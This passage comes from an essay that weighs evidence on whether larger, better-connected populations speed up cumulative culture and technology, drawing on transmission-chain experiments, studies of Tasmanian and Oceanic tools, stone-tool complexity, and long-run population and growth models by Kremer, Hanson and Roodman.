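Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that the reanalysis challenged only one of several findings, that the complex tool survived better in larger groups. The dispute is partly about what to compare the large groups with. Suppose that each player has a 20 percent chance of still making nets at the end, whatever the size of the group. At least one player will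 then still be making them in 36 percent of pairs and 97 percent of groups of 16. So the net could survive more often in large groups even if their members were no more likely to make it, or even somewhat less likely. But one remaining net maker can teach the others, and this protection against loss is part of what the hypothesis predicts. The reanalysis is a stronger objection to the claim that members of large groups become more skilled.

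In 2014, Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues published experiments using transmission chains, in which each generation of participants learns from the one before and teaches the next. Some chains had one person per generation and others had five. Participants copied a symbol in a complicated graphics program or tied a complicated knot, and passed on written instructions, finished work or video recordings. In the graphics task, which began with beginners, skill improved over ten generations in the chains of five but not in the chains of one. In the knot task, which began with trained experts, the chains of five were more likely to maintain the skill. The two tasks cover the improvement and loss of skill that Henrich's model describes.

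It is less clear how the groups of five achieved this. Kempe and Mesoudi say that participants, who could study all five predecessors, mostly copied the most successful one, as Henrich's model assumes. Derex and Mesoudi think combining information from several predecessors also helped.

Kempe and Mesoudi chose a jigsaw puzzle, a task in which it is easy to combine different people's work. They gave 80 students 12 minutes each to complete as much as possible of a 100-piece puzzle, without a picture of the finished image. After the first generation, participants could see either one or three partly completed puzzles from the previous generation. Over four generations, the number of correctly connected pieces rose when participants could see three puzzles but showed no significant trend when they could see only one. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five chains of participants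 in each condition. Jigsaws also favour larger groups, because someone who sees the sky in one puzzle and the trees in another can copy both.

### Experiments in which larger groups did not do better

Derex and Mesoudi counted five experiments that found a benefit of group size and two, both using paper planes, that did not. In 2010 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked participants to build planes that would fly as far as possible, after watching one, two or three predecessors build theirs. The planes did not improve faster or end up flying farther when participants had more predecessors to watch.

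Kempe and Mesoudi suggest that the task explains the result. The wings of one good plane may not suit the nose of another, so someone who combines two good designs can easily end up with a bad one. Another possible reason is that Caldwell and Millen gave everyone the same total time to study the planes, so people with more planes to study had less time for each.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) removed that second problem in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*. They had 543 students in Western Australia build planes under four conditions, with the same viewing time for every plane. Some students worked alone and built eight planes in a row. The others belonged to chains of eight generations, built one plane each, and learned from one, two or four predecessors.

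| Condition | Change in flight distance from the first to the eighth generation or attempt |
|---|---|
| Working alone | + 1.38 m |
| One predecessor | + 1.21 m |
| Two predecessors | + 0.22 m |
| Four predecessors | − 0.23 m |

The changes with two and four predecessors were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Larger groups still had the advantages that the hypothesis predicts, since their planes varied more and the best plane in the first generation flew further. Participants in all conditions copied better planes more closely than worse ones. But the more planes they saw, the less any new plane resembled its predecessors. Fay and colleagues suggest that four planes, each with its own folds and flight distance, were too much to keep in mind, though they acknowledge that people may also have copied less closely because they were mixing designs.

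Derex and Mesoudi object that participants could not choose whom to learn from. Participants had to spend a minute and a half on every plane, including the bad ones, whereas learners in Henrich's model go straight to the best teacher. Fay and colleagues designed the experiment this way to separate the effect of group size from the effect of being able to ignore poor examples. People outside the laboratory can usually ignore poor examples, so the result is not strong evidence against the hypothesis. It does show that having more people to learn from does not help unless learners can find the good ones and have time to study them properly.

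The chains with a single predecessor also fit Henrich's model awkwardly. With N = 1, ln N is zero, so skill can only rise if α is less than 0.577β, which means hardly anything is lost in copying. Folding paper planes is also a poor imitation of learning to build a canoe, because most students have folded planes before and can make a reasonable one without a teacher, while an apprentice canoe builder would get almost nowhere alone.

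### Too much contact

Fay and colleagues varied how many people a participant could learn from. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, kept group size constant and varied the contact between members. They divided 144 students in Montpellier into 24 groups of six. The players had to stop a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time into remedies. They started with six ingredients, which allow 56 mixtures, and had 72 attempts.

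Two of the 56 mixtures produced a new ingredient. Each new ingredient opened a separate line of development, A or B, in which players could discover two more ingredients, one after the other. After that, they could make progress only by mixing the third ingredient from line A with the third from line B, so a group that put all its effort into one line would get stuck.

In half the groups, each player saw the results of all five others after every attempt. In the other half, players worked in pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts. After that, individual players took turns visiting another pair for a few rounds.

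None of the 12 fully connected groups discovered the third ingredient on both lines. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups did, and all seven went on to combine the two ingredients. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 200 times. In the fully connected groups, players quickly adopted whatever scored best, so they all ended up on the same line. These groups were ahead early in the game, but their best remedy stopped improving after an average of 35 attempts.

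Even the partly connected groups needed some luck. In three of the five that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same line. In the other two, the pairs started on different lines but all settled on the more successful one after the visits.

Derex and Boyd designed the game to reward variety. They mention an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts in which better connected groups did better on a difficult search problem. Participants in that experiment were looking for the best spot on a map and could jump to any point at any time, so a group that had settled on a mediocre spot could still leave it. In the remedy game, however, players needed earlier discoveries to reach later ones. Derex and Boyd argue that real technology is more like the remedy game, and the history of many inventions supports them. The wheelbarrow, for example, combines a lever with a wheel.

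The game also left out the main disadvantage of isolation, which is that a small, isolated group can lose a technique when its only expert dies. Players could look up their own discoveries at any time, so a pair could not lose one. Derex and Boyd therefore expect that real populations do best with an intermediate amount of contact, but the experiment cannot show how much that is.

### Improvement without understanding

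People can improve a technique without knowing why it works. In 2019 Derex, Mesoudi and two colleagues tested this with a wheel that had a sliding weight on each of its four spokes. Participants were arranged in chains. Each moved the weights to try to make the wheel roll down a track as fast as possible, then passed their results on to the next person. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex 2022) explains that a wheel is easier to set spinning if the weights are close to the axle, and starts faster if they are unevenly distributed. The wheels became faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding of these effects did not improve.

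Derex thinks that something similar happened to the violin. Over several centuries, the sound holes in its ancestors changed from circles to f-shapes, which doubled the efficiency with which the air cavity produced sound. The holes then became about 30 percent longer over the next two centuries, which increased the power by about a further 60 percent. The speed of these changes is consistent with makers copying slightly inaccurately and keeping the louder instruments, though some makers may have experimented on purpose.

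Reasoning played a larger role in other experiments. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, compared people with simple learning programs and found that human reasoning contributed a great deal to innovation. But groups also made more complex objects than any isolated person could make in the same time. They did best when they were large and only partly connected, and when members could easily get information about others' work. This evidence suggests that groups benefit from being both social and smart, so it doesn't fully support Henrich's remark to Yong that for complex tools "it's better to be social than smart".

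These results are consistent if reasoning matters more for some kinds of progress than for others. The wheel had only 20,736 possible arrangements, and anyone could try any of them. Someone who moved the weights at random and kept whichever wheel was faster would eventually find a good one. Trial and error was not enough in the experiment by Yaman and colleagues, where people needed knowledge to choose what to combine.

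### Refining a technique and using a new natural phenomenon

Derex proposes that cumulative culture consists of two processes, which he calls Type I and Type II. In Type I, people refine a technique while relying on the same physical, chemical or biological effects as before. In Type II, they start to use an additional natural phenomenon.

He illustrates the difference with a spear. Chimpanzees sharpen branches with their teeth to hunt bushbabies. They could perhaps learn to bite more skilfully, but biting crushes and wets the fibres, which limits how sharp the point can get. A toolmaker who cuts the wood with a stone flake keeps it dry and stiff, and so can make a much sharper point. People can then refine the cutting until the tip becomes so thin that it breaks. Hardening the tip in a fire allows further improvement because heat changes the wood itself.

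Refinement slows as a technique approaches the best result its materials and physical principles allow. Derex argues that progress can go on indefinitely only if people keep finding additional phenomena to use, and that having more possible designs is not enough. In one experiment, children build the tallest tower they can from sticks and plasticine. Adding grains of rice would make countless new towers possible but would not let the children build a taller one.

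Using one phenomenon can also reveal others. People who kept a fire going to clear land would have noticed that it cooked food, hardened wood, made some stones easier to flake and turned plant material into glue. This is a reason to expect knowledge to help discovery. It is also a reason to expect progress to come in bursts, because using fire reveals many more new effects than using a stick to catch insects.

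Some phenomena, however, are of no use until people have mastered others. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light objects, but they could do nothing with electricity. Wood that springs back when bent is useless to a hunter until someone fits it into a working bow. Inventions like these take effort before they bring any reward, so trial and error alone is unlikely to produce them. Derex concludes that creating them depends more on reasoning and planning than refinement does.

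The boundary between the two processes is not always sharp. A longer violin sound hole is clearly a refinement, but whether a new aeroplane wing shape uses a new phenomenon depends on how finely we divide up aerodynamics. The distinction still helps in judging the experiments. Derex admits that researchers, himself included, have studied refinement almost exclusively. Their tasks have a best possible result, such as the best arrangement of weights on a wheel, the greatest distance a sheet of paper can fly, or a finished jigsaw. The remedy game comes closer to open-ended invention, since new ingredients make new mixtures possible, but Derex and Boyd had decided in advance that there would be 16 of them.

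He expects larger populations to help with new phenomena too, because they try more things and are less likely to forget what works. The prediction is reasonable, but the laboratory evidence for it is indirect.

### Higher skill or faster improvement

Most of these experiments tested whether larger groups reach a higher level of skill. The feedback loop can accelerate only if greater knowledge also speeds up later discoveries or leads more people to look for them. The researchers set the size of each group, so groups that made better tools did not grow. And when a task has a best solution, progress must slow as people approach it, even if knowledge speeds up invention elsewhere.

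Another limitation is that these experiments are short. The 72 attempts in the remedy game took little more than half an hour, and the four generations of jigsaw solvers had 48 minutes in total. An apprentice may need years to learn a craft, and then has to earn a living from it. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines*, a 2022 overview, describes such experiments as useful for separating causes but says they may not resemble real conditions.

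To measure the knowledge exponent φ, researchers would have to hold group size constant, vary how much members already know, and compare how much they add. A 2018 experiment by Pierce Edmiston, Derex and Gary Lupyan came fairly close. Participants in a computer game made axes from wood and rock, felled trees with them, and built totem poles from the logs. Those who inherited more knowledge from their predecessors spent more time remaking what their predecessors had made, and had less time left to invent anything new.

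This effect lowers φ, while the ability to choose better combinations, as in the experiment by Yaman and colleagues, raises it. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so we cannot tell from them which effect is stronger. In a model by Mesoudi, people eventually spend all their time learning what earlier generations knew, and progress stops.

Specialisation can postpone that point, because nobody has to learn everything. Derex cites a study of Hollywood by Peeter Tinits and Oleg Sobchuk, who found that the average film involved about eight people with seven different jobs in the 1910s, and about 604 people with 283 jobs in the 2000s. The largest group in the arrowhead experiment had 16 members, all doing the same job.

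## Comparisons of isolated societies and of ancient tools

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. People in regions of very different sizes then had almost no contact with one another until European ships arrived. This was a natural experiment, in which events outside anyone's control kept groups apart for thousands of years, far longer than experimenters could.

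### Regions separated by the sea

Kremer compared five such regions: the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island near Tasmania. He assumed that all regions started with similar technology and the same number of people per square kilometre, so he used land area in place of initial population. In his model larger populations invent more, so larger regions should develop technology faster.

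By 1500, just after Columbus restored contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked several of the mainland's tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. Radiocarbon dates suggest that the last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated the island.

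The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If size made no difference, this order would be one of 24 equally likely orders for the four inhabited regions, or one of 120 for all five.

Kremer also used the model to predict how densely people would live in each region:

1/d = 1/d₀ − k·t·T

Here d is the number of people per square kilometre after t years of isolation, d₀ is the number at the start, and T is the region's land area. The constant k reflects how inventive each person is and how strongly population responds to better technology. Kremer chose k to give the right density for the Old World in 1500 and then used the same value for the other regions.

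| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model's ranking of the regions is better evidence than its numerical predictions. The model correctly predicts that density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly rise, but its prediction for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimated population. That estimate is itself at the low end of the published range, so the true gap may be larger. The prediction for the Old World is also very sensitive to k. If k were 1 percent higher, the predicted density there would become infinite before 1500.

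Even the ranking can only help rule out chance, not other explanations. A larger landmass has more kinds of climate and probably more wild plants and animals worth farming, and these advantages could have produced the same order. The order of Australia and Tasmania depends on a judgement about their tools, since their estimated densities overlap. Flinders Island adds little evidence, because a very small group can die out for many reasons.

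Kremer's theory is about the speed of progress, and this comparison, unlike most later studies, can provide evidence about speed. If the regions started with similar technology, the differences in 1500 reflect how fast each had progressed on average. But a single end point doesn't show whether progress sped up within any region.

Kremer adds that Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC. Immigrants from the continent brought farming about 1,500 years later, and other immigrants brought metalworking around 2300 BC. This is stronger evidence for the value of contact with other societies than for that of a large population.

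### Fishing tools in Oceania

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the tools that ten Pacific island populations used to catch fish and other seafood around the time of early European contact. According to RDocumentation, their dataset lists each culture's population, contact with other islands (low or high), number of tools and average tool complexity.

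The researchers measured a tool's complexity by counting its working parts, called technounits. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one unit and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever as 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. The smallest toolkit had 13 tools, while Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71.

Two earlier studies of groups living on continents had found no such link. Kline and Boyd argue that these studies did not test the theory, because nobody knew how much contact the groups had. People in a small village can learn from everyone in the surrounding region if they trade and marry widely. Island populations have clearer boundaries, although people also travel between islands. With only ten cases and two levels of contact, the island data can't give a reliable estimate of how much contact contributes.

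The direction of causation is also unclear. Better fishing tools feed more people, so in a Malthusian economy the islands with better tools would have larger populations even if population had no effect on invention. Baker's study of indigenous cultures found effects in both directions. And a comparison at one date can't show whether a small population has few tools because it invented less or because it forgot more.

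### Did Tasmanians lose skills?

Tasmania is the best-known possible case of a society losing technology. Rhys Jones argued in 1971 that Tasmanian technology had slowly declined since the end of the ice age, and Henrich developed his 2004 model of imperfect copying to explain why. Once the sea had separated them from the mainland, Tasmanians could learn only from one another, and Henrich argued that they were too few to maintain difficult skills. If this is right, the feedback between population and technology can also work in reverse, because a smaller population loses skills and the land then supports fewer people.

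The evidence for the decline is thin. After the separation, mainland Australians may have invented many of the tools that Tasmanians lacked, in which case Tasmanians never lost them. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, say that bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. Tasmanians made these easily by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. After giving them up, they still wove baskets and built seaworthy bark canoes, which is harder. If the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills, one would expect the canoes to disappear before the bone points.

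The anthropologist Dwight Read had disputed Henrich's use of Tasmania years earlier. Part of Henrich's reply (2006) was that by "skill" he also meant knowledge. Read answered in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that the defence failed. When Vaesen and colleagues renewed the criticism, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues responded in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left the discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. They added that a tool has to be judged together with everything it is used with. Bone points, for example, might have been part of a more demanding technique, but someone would have to show this.

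The Tasmanian evidence therefore shows that people stopped making a tool, but not that they had lost the ability to make it. They may have had less use for it.

Henrich and colleagues have a better example of how a craft can be lost. Tongans lost a weaving technique after European contact and began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. In 2015 Bell studied Tongan women who were learning the technique. Their results followed the lopsided distribution that Henrich's model assumes, and Bell's estimates suggested that the skill could decay if the teachers were not good enough. But the study tests how learners fall short of their teachers, not whether larger populations lose fewer skills.

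### Whom people learn from

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption in Henrich's model that everyone copies the most skilled person. Ethnographers mostly report that people in small societies learn from their parents. In simulations where children learn only from a parent, population size has no effect on skill.

Henrich and colleagues reply that the 2004 paper already covered a mixture of the two. If people copy the best expert a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in average skill per generation is

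Δz = p·[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

With p at 0.1, skill rises or falls at a tenth of the original speed, but the critical population size does not change. Population stops mattering only if p is exactly zero. The equation assumes that, on average, no skill is lost when children learn from their parents. If children usually ended up somewhat less skilled than their parents, the critical size would be larger.

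The field evidence also favours a mixture of learning from parents and from other people. Aka foragers in central Africa said they had learned most skills from their parents, but boys learned elephant hunting from great hunters. The Aka had also recently taken up the crossbow, and the first users could not have learned it from their parents.

Vaesen and colleagues make a stronger point against Henrich's explanation of Tasmania, which assumes that people switch to simpler tools when their skill declines. Suppose an epidemic kills the best net makers and the daily catch falls from 100 fish to 90. Instead of switching to a hand line, people might practise more, trade for food, or carry on with slightly worse nets, especially as there are fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues answer that losing part of a technique can make the whole of it useless. For example, a hunter who can't make a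 bowstring can't use a bow. Who is right probably depends on the tool.

### Population or environmental risk

For hunter-gatherers, the main rival explanation is environmental risk. Where a failed hunt can mean starvation, people have more reason to make elaborate, specialised tools. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, Read (2012) points to the Polar Inuit and the Angmaksalik Inuit of Greenland, who had complex tools despite having only a few hundred people in each group. He found that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depended on a combination of risk and how often people moved during the year.

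The Inuit show that necessity can produce complex tools in small groups. Read says that they directly contradict Henrich's model, but this is too strong, because the critical population size in the model depends on how hard a skill is to copy and can be only a few hundred. Nobody has measured how much skill learners lose in copying an Inuit harpoon, so we don't know whether the Inuit contradict the model.

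Mark Collard and colleagues tested the two explanations statistically. One of their studies, which *Tool use as adaptation* summarises, covered North American foragers in the early period of contact with Europeans. Toolkits were richer where the risk of food shortage was higher, as measured by rainfall in the driest month, and population had no detectable effect. But their *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013) found that population was the only significant predictor of toolkit richness in 40 small societies that produced their own food. It accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools for getting food and 39 percent of that in their total number of parts (with all quantities on a logarithmic scale).

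Vaesen, Collard and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population with at least one other explanation for the complexity of tools. Two of them, on Oceania and on food producers, supported population as an explanation. The other six did not, and in four of those only risk was related to complexity.

Henrich and colleagues object that this count makes the negative evidence look stronger than it is. Three of the six studies used the same or very similar data, and one contained no empirical test. More importantly, they argue that these studies measured the wrong population. Collard treated the Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California as separate groups, although they used a common shell currency and traded over long distances. If ten groups of a few hundred people exchange ideas freely, each can draw on the knowledge of several thousand. Comparing a group of 200 with a group of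 400 would then not measure the effect of population.

This is a good explanation for the negative results, but it doesn't make them evidence for the theory. To test the theory on foragers, researchers would have to measure how many people shared knowledge, using evidence other than their tools. The finding about risk still held when Collard and colleagues allowed for contact between groups. Risk and population could both matter.

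The results for islanders and food producers are harder to dismiss, but they may have a different cause from the one in Henrich's model. Larger societies usually have more specialists, and a full-time canoe builder gets more practice than a farmer who builds one canoe every few years. Neither of the two positive studies controlled for specialisation. Henrich and colleagues reply that specialisation depends on a large, connected population. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), which rejects Henrich's model, accepts that population can be related to complex technology in some other way. This disagreement matters less for the feedback loop than for the model, because more people would lead to better tools either way.

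Almost all these studies compare how many tools people had, not how quickly they invented them. A partial exception is Lindell Bromham's finding, cited by Henrich and colleagues, that larger Polynesian populations gained new words faster and smaller ones lost words faster. This is direct evidence about speed, but the pattern may be different for tools, because inventing a word takes almost no effort and words do not themselves provide food.

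### Stone tools over 3.3 million years

Kline and Boyd also concluded from Oceania that ancient populations with similar minds may have left very different tools behind. In 2009 Adam Powell and two colleagues used this idea to explain why complex tools and ornaments became common at different times in different parts of the world. They estimated ancient population densities from genetic data and argued that the change came once a region was populous enough. Vaesen and colleagues point out that a later genetic study suggests Africa's population was shrinking at the time of the change and Europe's was at a historic low. When two genetic estimates disagree this much, neither is a firm basis for the argument.

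Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the steps, or procedural units, needed to make stone tools. Knocking flakes off a stone takes few steps, while first shaping the stone to control the next flake takes more. Paige and Perreault compared these counts with the most steps an untaught individual could work out alone, which is the threshold for cumulative culture.

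ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years* describes a dataset of 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites. Until 1.8 million years ago, the sequences had two to four steps. Over the next 1.2 million years, the longest reached seven. By around 600,000 years ago, sequences had up to 18 steps, and Paige and Perreault conclude that toolmakers were by then building on the knowledge of earlier generations.

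Other finds fit this date. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) mentions hearths, the controlled use of fire, and structures made from logs that people cut with stone blades fixed to handles. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of tools from Jaljulia, Israel, also interprets some elaborate handaxes as products of cumulative culture. If the date is right, cumulative culture may be older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans.

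The date is better understood as the latest likely start, since the actual start may have been earlier. People can learn a simple technique from others even if they could have invented it themselves, and such learning would not show up in the count. Wooden tools, baskets and knowledge of plants have mostly left no trace. The sample is also small for such a long period, with about one sequence for every 53,000 years, so a rare complex technique could easily be missing from the early part. An earlier paper, *Complexity and technological evolution*, argued that no dataset then available could adequately test whether technology in general becomes more complex. Paige and Perreault's data cover only stone tools, so they cannot settle that question either.

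Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, an early and simple kind of flaked stone, and found no gap long enough to suggest that toolmakers had forgotten how to make them. This is consistent with unbroken teaching from one generation to the next, but also with repeated reinvention, if the tools were simple enough. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that deliberate flaking began about 3.89 million years ago, but warns that this figure is more precise than the dates behind it. On that estimate, toolmakers took more than three million years to get from the first flakes to sequences of 18 steps.

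The apparent acceleration from four steps to seven and then to 18 is hard to interpret, because a tool that takes twice as many steps is not necessarily twice as useful, and the toolmakers' brains were evolving too. Kremer's population series rises from 125,000 people a million years ago to 1 million about 300,000 years ago, so population may have grown along with the complexity of tools. These figures are too rough to show whether population growth made better tools possible or resulted from the extra food they provided.

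## Population and output over ten thousand years

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They had 24 estimates, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), and arrived at this formula:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is world population and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, and it doubles each time half of the remaining years have passed. This is hyperbolic growth, with B almost exactly 1. The .87 falls in mid-November, so they announced that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

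Animals usually multiply more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive.

The formula worked well for about three decades. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, and the actual number was about 5.3 billion. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the formula was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than most demographers' forecasts, and population began to fall behind it around 1993. The gap then widened quickly, because birth rates were falling while the formula required ever faster growth. For the start of 2020 the formula gives almost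 27 billion.

The world had about 8.3 billion people when the date passed, according to Geekweek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026), published that day. This number is itself an estimate. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) reports that the US Census Bureau had projected 8.2 billion for July 2026, so even with modern censuses the figures differ by about 100 million people.

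### Kremer's regressions

Unlike von Foerster and his colleagues, Kremer had an economic theory. It predicted that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, and he tested this prediction with a longer series of population estimates.

Michael Kremer divided the time from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and compared the average population growth rate in each with the population at its start. In the simplest version of the test, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth 0.52 percentage points higher. The fitted line passes almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts.

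| Start of period | Population (millions) | Annual growth from the fitted line | Annual growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, but this figure overstates how well the model fits. Growth rates differed by whole percentage points in the last two centuries and by hundredths of a point in antiquity, so the recent periods largely determine the fit. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, the line accounted for 62 percent of the variation, although its slope hardly changed. He also estimated B from the data instead of setting it to 1, and got values from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the weights and on whether he included the years after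 1960.

Kremer argued that random mistakes in the population figures would make his test harder to pass. If historians underestimate the population in the year 1000 but get 1100 right, growth during that century will look too fast and will start from a population that looks too small. Such mistakes make small populations appear to grow quickly, which is the opposite of his prediction.

Mistakes caused by a historian's theory are a more serious problem, because the test might then only recover the theory. Kremer's main source was the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He thought they assumed that population rose after great inventions and then levelled off, which would also work against his model. He got similar results from three other sets of estimates, and from separate figures for Europe, China and India.

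Kremer compared averages over very long periods to show that population growth had accelerated before industrialisation. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and by 0.073 percent between the year 1 and 1600. He also tested whether the relationship between population and growth changed in 1800. He found no change using all the data, but he found one when he left out the years after 1960.

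### Growth as a series of modes

Historians often describe the past as long periods of steady growth separated by a few great transitions. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) turns this description into a mathematical model. It uses estimates of world output by the economist Brad De Long, who derived the early values from population by assuming that most people lived near subsistence.

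In Hanson's model, each way of living has its own constant growth rate. A fast-growing new sector can exist inside a slow-growing economy for a long time before anyone notices its effect on total output. If the old sector produces 1,000 units and the new one produces 1, doubling the new sector raises total output by only 0.1 percent. After ten doublings, the new sector is larger than the old one, and the whole economy starts to grow at close to the new sector's rate.

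Hanson first added the sectors together. Four exponential terms gave an average error of 1.8 percent, while the best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10 percent and became infinite in 2004. He then tried a formula that lets sectors help or replace one another:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs that the old and new modes would produce, and C is the combined output. If a is 1, the formula is a simple sum. A higher value makes the transition more abrupt, and a value close to zero makes it very gradual. With this formula, three modes fitted slightly better than a sum of four modes had.

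| Mode | Doubling time | Date at which it became the largest | Transition exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 0.094 |

Hanson interprets the high exponent for farming as a sign that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. Industry and farming, by contrast, benefited each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

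The date for industry is late because the transition is very gradual, and this late date makes the model easy to check against recent growth. In 2020, when the two modes are equally large, the formula implies growth of about 5.5 percent a year, halfway between their separate rates. The world economy grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019. Hanson's preferred model therefore overestimated the acceleration, as von Foerster's had, but by much less.

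Hanson also used the ratios between past doubling times to estimate how fast a further mode would grow. Farming had a doubling time about 240 times shorter than hunting, and industry had one about 150 times shorter than farming. He took a third ratio from the transition from the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, to the growth of the hunting population. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

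The precision of this estimate depends on the choice of formula. With the sum of four exponentials, the same method gives doubling times from less than three weeks to four years. His estimates of when the next mode might arrive range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the formula and on what he assumes past transitions had in common. Three ratios are thin evidence, especially since one of them concerns animal brains.

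Hanson also tested his models by fitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted a 22-fold increase because it placed the transition to industry 40 years too late. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time was almost the same as with the full data, so he trusted his growth rates more than his dates. Because the transition was already under way in 1900, the test gives no evidence that anyone could have predicted industry from the growth of farming.

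Hanson's wording became more cautious over time. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. In the later version, which *A note on historical economic growth* quotes, he wrote "could see" instead. In the abstract of December 2000, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode.

### Roodman's model with random shocks

A smooth curve cannot represent plagues, wars or lucky inventions, which can also affect later growth. The Black Death, for example, left a smaller population, which then had to grow from a lower level. The usual method misses this lasting effect because it fits the curve first and treats each departure from it as a separate error.

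Roodman built a model of gross world product since 10,000 BCE in which shocks have lasting effects. At every moment, growth depends on chance and on the current size of the economy, so a shock that changes the economy's size also changes its later growth. With B at his estimate of 0.55, a disaster that destroys a third of output also lowers the expected growth rate afterwards by about a fifth. A lucky invention raises expected growth, so one early success can make later ones come sooner.

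He preferred output to population because he considers it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. He started in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are even more speculative.

He then used the fitted model to simulate alternative histories starting from the world economy of 10,000 BCE. In one of 20 simulations the economy exploded before 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. Across 10,000 simulations, the historical series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, so actual history was close to a typical outcome of the model. The median simulated economy became infinite in 1527.

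When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. These figures assume the model is right, so they are not probabilities for the real world. They account for random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong, which is far more likely than 1 in 10^69.

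Roodman also checked how surprising each new value was, given only the model and the earlier data. For 1820, he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the simulations, so the economy had grown faster than in about 19 out of 20 of them. He repeated this for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019.

If the model were right, the 14 results would be spread evenly across the percentiles, in no particular order. But the results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and a run of three that high would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The 1870 and 1913 results are especially strong evidence against the model, because its predictions for those years already reflected the earlier fast growth. The four results since 1990 were all low.

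Nineteenth-century growth was faster than the long-run pattern implied, and recent growth has been slower. Roodman accepts that the nineteenth century broke with the past and that his model is not flexible enough to account for something as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. Although the series as a whole lies close to the middle of the model's simulations, the model does not capture these shifts in growth.

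### Why Roodman does not forecast infinite output

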